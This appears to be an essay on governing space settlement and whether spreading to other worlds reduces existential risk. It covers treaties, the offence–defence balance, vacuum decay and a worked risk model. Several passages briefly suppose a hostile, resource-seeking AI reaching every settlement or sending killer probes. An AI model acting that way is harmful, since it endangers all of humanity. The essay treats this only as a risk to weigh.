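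The study makes one route to exclusive control look unlikely but does not rule out others. Moorhouse did not examine attacks on launch sites or on rockets in flight, and says these could be far more effective. A leader might also gain control without blocking anyone, by growing faster than its rivals and taking the resources before they arrived.

### Whether early rules would survive

Moorhouse acknowledges that people may later have much better ideas about governing space, in which case a treaty written now could lock in worse rules. He replies that this counts much more against campaigning for particular laws than against cautious research. The more likely washout is, the less reason there is to worry about lasting harm from a bad early rule.

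MacAskill proposes giving new rules an expiry date. He cites Intelsat, the international project that built the first global communications satellite network. Its members began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. Forethought credits the temporary terms with helping to bring in countries other than the United States. However, New START expired when relations between its members were poor, and rules for space could likewise expire just as a race began. A 20-year rule could still be useful if it prevented an irreversible land grab during that time.

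Moorhouse hopes that governments will readily give up distant claims because they discount the far future, but the historical evidence is mixed. In a 1967 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up any claim to the Moon two years before anyone landed there, and neither has formally gone back on it. But no major space power ratified the 1979 Moon Agreement, even though mining was decades away. Once mining began to look possible, Congress adopted a reading of the 1967 treaty that suited American companies.

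Transformative AI could put space resources within reach very quickly, and this possibility raises the hardest objection to answer against planning space governance early. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a critic asked Moorhouse to suppose that a self-sustaining Mars settlement would take 80 years without advanced AI, but that such AI arrived in 60. If the AI was hostile, nobody would be left to use the governance plans. If it was benevolent and far more intelligent than people, it could redo 60 years of work in five years or less. Another reader objected that this argument would count against almost any cause except AI safety. The critic replied that health programmes help people in the meantime, whereas rules for space settlements have no benefit until the settlements exist.

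Moorhouse conceded most of this, agreeing that space will matter greatly this century only if transformative AI arrives, and that probably not much early work on governance would survive it. But he thought the chance was "not quite zero" that a firm conclusion reached beforehand, such as a decision not to start settling space right away, would make a difference. He also said that anyone certain that it wouldn't should doubt all efforts to improve governance, or even people's values, before AI arrives. The critic partly agreed about values, since persuading people to care about others might still matter, but expected a well-designed AI to work out the policy questions itself.

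Stone's stronger reply is that AI might transform technology without settling who is in charge. Several rival companies or countries might each control powerful AI systems, or leaders might ignore wise advice from an AI. The existing distribution of power would then carry over. Stone expects physical access to places such as the lunar poles to last, along with existing institutions and military systems. But little of this exists yet beyond Earth orbit, and nobody controls a lunar pole or mines asteroids on any scale. Stone accepts that work on space governance matters more if an intelligence explosion comes nearer to 2060 than to 2030. If it comes early, the advantages most likely to carry over are the ability to launch rockets and laws that let companies keep what they find, and the United States already leads in both.

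## Whether spreading to other worlds makes humanity safer

The case for dispersal, or spreading humanity over several self-sustaining settlements, is that no single disaster could then kill everyone. Survivors elsewhere might even repopulate the Earth. 80,000 Hours accepts that dispersal would make humanity more resilient. In the very long run, humanity can survive only by spreading beyond Earth, which will probably become uninhabitable within about a billion years. Some stars will be able to support life for at least tens of thousands of times longer.

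The argument that spreading to other worlds makes humanity safer holds only if a settlement can survive without help from Earth and the disaster stays on the world where it began.

### What a second settlement would need

Mars falls well short of the first condition. According to 80,000 Hours, its atmosphere is about 1% as dense as Earth's, its surface gets around 50 times as much radiation, and its soil is toxic to people. An early base would need a constant supply of parts, fuel and people from Earth, so if Earth's factories stopped, the base would fail soon afterwards.

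Christopher Lankhof tests the second condition in *Security Among The Stars* (2023), an essay for a Swiss research fellowship on existential risk, by going through the widely accepted existential risks one at a time. Spreading to other planets immediately reduces the danger from supervolcanoes but does nothing about a rogue AI. A catastrophe in one settlement could also cause others to collapse. Preventing this costs money, and Lankhof finds a trade-off between making a settlement financially viable and making it secure. A town on Mars that bought its computer chips from Earth would be cheaper to run, but might not last long after the deliveries stopped.

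Lankhof also hopes for indirect benefits, such as better shelter technology and the awe people feel on seeing Earth from space. The technology seems more likely to help than the awe, since weapons have been put in orbit despite decades of photographs of the whole Earth.

Shelters on Earth might offer the same protection for less money. One reader of Lankhof's essay guessed that very good ones would be "wildly cheaper and easier" than colonies and offer most of the same benefits. Another replied that people are bad at staying isolated when leaving is easy, and a single resident who slipped out could bring a pandemic back into the bunker. Nobody could slip out of a Mars colony that way. The second reader also thought a colony could be a useful backup before it was fully self-sufficient, perhaps by the 2050s, if it could outlast a plague on Earth and still make a couple of trips home. That date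 looks optimistic, given that nobody has been to Mars yet. For the next few decades, shelters seem the better protection against pandemics and nuclear winter, though neither shelters nor colonies would do much against a hostile AI.

### Rendall's defence of dispersal

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that settling space could lower the risk of extinction enough to save the longtermist case for trying to prevent extinction. He argues more broadly that when existential risk is high, preventing one disaster achieves less, because another will probably follow. Suppose the chance of extinction is 10% in every century. Humanity would then survive nine more centuries on average, and removing all of this century's risk would raise that only to ten. The benefit becomes astronomical only if humanity is passing through a "time of perils", after which the risk falls sharply and stays low.

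Matthew Rendall, a scholar of international relations, replies in *Space settlement and the time of perils* that humanity could still have a vast future even if only a few settlements survived. He expects distance to make war difficult and pointless. Bolivia and Bhutan do not fight each other, presumably because they have so little to do with one another, and barriers such as the Amazon may help explain why South American countries have fought so few wars.

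Dangerous ideas and software can travel between worlds more easily than armies. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that disease, war and tyranny on one planet would make them somewhat more likely on others, and that a hostile AI would probably reach them all. Rendall answers that a message does no harm unless somebody receives it. Some groups would leave Earth to get away from everyone else, and might work hard to block all contact. Rendall admits that some messages would still get through, as even totalitarian states failed to stop people listening to foreign radio.

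A reader objected that a hostile AI would not need anyone to listen, because sending a killer probe is far easier than sending a colony. A spacecraft can already reach Pluto in about ten years. Rendall thought an AI would need strange motives to hunt down isolated settlers, but the reader replied that an AI seeking every available resource would have the same reason to take Pluto as to take Earth. Rendall's suggestion that some settlements might survive by giving up modern technology is weaker still. Another reader noted that living anywhere but Earth probably takes technology at least as good as today's, and settlers on Mars who gave it up would have no air to breathe.

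Rendall gives good reason to think that some settlements could escape a disaster, but much less reason to think that they could escape an intelligent enemy. He acknowledges that trying to settle space might create worse dangers than it removes, and he doesn't claim to have shown that people should do it.

### Why separate worlds might fight

The 80,000 Hours profile describes several ways life beyond Earth could turn out badly. Open space might favour attackers, or reward pioneers who want only to claim more territory than their neighbours. People might be physically unable to escape a cruel government for a friendlier one. Groups living far apart would also feel less pressure to conform, so their values could more easily drift in a bad direction. However, Moorhouse notes that the resources of space could keep economies growing for centuries longer, which would make conflict less likely if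 stagnation causes it.

In *Risks of space colonization* (2021), Marko Kovic calls settling space humanity's best bet for long-term survival but thinks the dangers could outweigh the benefits. Kovic expects colonies that can support themselves to seek independence, which could start a war with Earth. Colonies might also fight each other as their cultures grow apart, particularly if poor transport and communication let mistrust build up. Extremists who reject everyone else's moral standards might found some colonies. The first risk complicates the case for spreading to other worlds, because a colony is a good backup only if it can survive without Earth, and being self-sufficient gives it less reason to obey Earth.

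The most thorough case against expansion is *Dark Skies* (2020), by the political scientist Daniel Deudney. He expects many inhabited worlds to form an anarchy, with no authority above them, that would be highly prone to total war. Settlers would need to move asteroids, which would also let them make "planetoid bombs" with millions of times the destructive potential of all nuclear weapons. Their descendants might evolve into separate species with even less reason to spare each other. Deudney would give up large-scale settlement and use space to make Earth safer, for instance through arms control.

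Ruhl's doubts about whether anyone could aim an asteroid at the Earth apply less here than in the near term, because miners who routinely steered asteroids would have solved that problem.

Ian Crawford, a planetary scientist, agrees that ungoverned expansion into space would be dangerous, but he doesn't think people should abandon expansion. In *Brightening the Skies*, Crawford (2022) argues that humanity needs stronger global institutions anyway, to deal with nuclear weapons and climate change. He argues that if people can build these institutions on Earth, they can extend them into space, starting with a stronger UN or a world space agency and eventually moving towards a federation of planets. Deudney's pessimism about space does rest largely on pessimism about politics on Earth. But a federation would also have to learn of problems and respond to them, which gets harder with distance.

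A message takes between about 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, and a ship takes months. Earth could govern Mars roughly as European empires governed their colonies, many of which eventually broke away. News would travel faster than it did then, but troops would not. Even this kind of government would fail between stars, where Baumann gives a minimum of 8.6 years for a message to reach the nearest star and a reply to return. *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space*, a Nautilus article by the philosopher Émile Torres, compares a government on that scale to police who turn up three weeks after a robbery.

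Baumann's built-in enforcement would avoid the need to call for help, but the founders would have to foresee which acts to forbid and build a system their descendants could not dismantle. Such a system could stop a colony from building weapons, but it could also keep a tyrant in power, and nobody outside could correct it.

### Whether attack or defence has the advantage

Much of the dispute is about the offence–defence balance, which is whether attacking is easier or harder than defending with a given technology and geography. If a surprise attack can destroy a settlement before it responds, each settlement is safest if it strikes first. Each knows that the others can see this, so fear alone could start a war between settlements that have no quarrel, and every new settlement adds a possible attacker. If defence is easier, a hostile neighbour can do little harm, and having more settlements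 improves humanity's chances of survival.

80,000 Hours lists as an open research question whether independent settlements would live in "a world full of first strikes" or in relative peace. Moorhouse thinks the answer depends on politics as well as weapons, and nobody knows what either will look like by the time such settlements exist.

Several physical arguments favour defence. A distant attacker has to concentrate a great deal of energy on a tiny area, and the target can make the attacker miss by moving unpredictably. Someone firing a laser at a habitat 4.3 light years away would see it where it was 4.3 years ago, and the beam would take another 4.3 years to arrive. One of Rendall's readers cited an estimate that lasers are effective only within about one light second against targets that can react, which is less than the distance to the Moon. Rendall adds that most scholars who find the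 idea of an offence–defence balance useful think it tends to favour defence on Earth, though they disagree about whether it can be measured.

These arguments are weaker within the solar system. Deudney compares a settled solar system to the scattered islands of Polynesia, "with hydrogen bombs". Rendall replies that the bombs matter less if they take a long time to arrive, but Deudney thinks beams from giant lasers could cross the inner solar system about as quickly as missiles now cross the Earth. Attackers can also predict a planet's position years ahead, and a domed settlement would be easy to wreck. The danger of war may therefore be greatest early on, when there are few settlements and all of them are within reach of each other.

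In *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (2025), Stone assumed that any defence would eventually fail. Stone pointed out that people have spent thousands of years creating countries, but nuclear weapons could destroy any of them within an hour. By 2026, Stone thought that basic physics favoured defenders, but that nobody could yet say by how much.

Good rules would still be needed even if defence were strong. Moorhouse says in a footnote that early decisions could be more influential if regions of space are easy to protect. Whoever settled a region first would be hard to dislodge, however badly they ran it. Strong defence would therefore make lock-in more likely, even as it made war less likely.

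### Disasters that could spread everywhere

Stone also gives an argument against dispersal that doesn't depend on war. Some disasters might spread from one star system to all the others. Someone could release self-copying machines that attack every civilisation they find. Physicists have speculated about strange matter, which might convert ordinary matter on contact, and about vacuum decay, in which space collapses into a more stable state and the collapse spreads at the speed of light. Distance would delay these disasters but not stop them, and any of many independent civilisations could start one.

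If each of N civilisations has a chance p of starting such a disaster in a century, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. If p is one in a million, a single civilisation is very safe, but a million civilisations have a 63% chance of at least one disaster each century. Ord made a similar point in reply to Stone, saying that a hundred billion settled star systems would face a hundred billion centuries' worth of this risk every century. He thought people might get the risk on one world down to 1% a century without much trouble, but was less sure that anyone could make it billions of times smaller.

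Stone concludes that people should ban interstellar travel until they know how to govern a galaxy. Stone admits that a suitable government would closely resemble God, because it would have to know every way such a disaster could happen, watch for all of them and be able to stop anyone who tried to cause one.

The weakest part of the argument is its physics. Stone gave vacuum decay a 50% chance of being possible, based partly on a survey of experts. A reader pointed out that the experts thought it much less likely that anyone could cause it on purpose. Stone replied that sufficiently advanced technology could bring about anything the laws of physics allow. The reader gave the counterexample of a black hole far heavier than all the matter in the observable universe, which nobody could build even though physicists can describe it.

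Having more civilisations also raises the risk only if a disaster such as vacuum decay, which would have to be possible for even a hundred billion civilisations to trigger it, can happen at all. The chance of doom therefore can't exceed the chance that such a disaster is possible. By 2026, Stone's estimate of that chance ranged from 20% to 70% "depending on the day".

If the danger is real, less drastic measures than a ban may address it. One reader suggested sending AI monitors with the settlers to enforce a few laws, which is close to Baumann's proposal and could be abused in the same way. Ord suggested that most settlements might have no people, or only people without the means to cause such a disaster. Stone later suggested that advanced civilisations might come to agree about ethics, in which case few would want to take the risk. Ord's idea looks most promising because it needs no constant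 supervision, but someone would still have to stop those settlements from acquiring the technology later.

### A worked example

The following illustration adapts a simple model that Ord proposed, with invented numbers. Suppose each of n settlements has a 10% chance of local ruin in a century, and a 0.1% chance of starting a disaster that destroys all of them. Every event is independent, and humanity dies out if every settlement suffers local ruin or if anyone starts the universal disaster. The total risk is:

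1 − (1 − 0.1ⁿ)(0.999)ⁿ

| Settlements | All ruined locally | Universal disaster | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.1% | 10.1% |
| 2 | 1% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| 10 | Almost 0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 100 | Almost 0% | 9.5% | 9.5% |

Adding a second settlement removes most of the danger, and three settlements are the safest number. With a hundred, the danger is almost as high as with one. In Ord's own version, which put the chance of starting a universal disaster at one in a million, the safest number was about six.

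The early gains depend on local disasters being independent. If there were also a 1% chance of a disaster that ruined every settlement at once, as a hostile AI from Earth might, the risk with three settlements would be 1.4% instead of 0.4%, and adding more settlements could never bring it below 1%. The later rise depends on every settlement being equally likely to start a universal disaster. If only ten of the hundred could start one, the total risk would be about 1% instead of 9.5%. Over many centuries, the model's results also depend on survivors rebuilding the ruined settlements.

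The model does not include war. Three settlements make three pairs of possible enemies, but a hundred make 4,950. If any pair could start a war that destroyed everyone, the danger would grow much faster than the number of settlements. If defence is strong, though, most of those pairs would add little danger.

### Safe settlement before early settlement

Even people who want humanity to settle space disagree about whether to hurry. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, recommends putting less effort into colonies and more into preventing disasters that could end civilisation, so that later generations get the chance to settle space. Kovic likewise thinks that reducing existing risks may do more for the long-term future than settling space sooner. The astronomer Milan Ćirković, replying to Torres in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, calls Torres's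 picture of endless war largely flawed and warns that people might delay or prevent settlement because of it.

80,000 Hours favors caution, following the argument about delay in Bostrom's paper "Astronomical Waste". If a future in space would last a billion years, raising the chance of reaching it by one percentage point is worth ten million years of that future.

Delaying settlement could make humanity less safe, in addition to losing the time counted in that argument. In the worked example, a century spent on one world instead of two adds about nine percentage points to the risk of extinction. That would be a strong reason to hurry if self-sustaining settlements were nearly ready, but they are a long way off. A rushed base that still needed supplies from Earth would add rivalry without providing a backup. According to the profile, people should prioritize reducing the risks of settlement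 over speeding it up, as long as the two are roughly as easy as each other.
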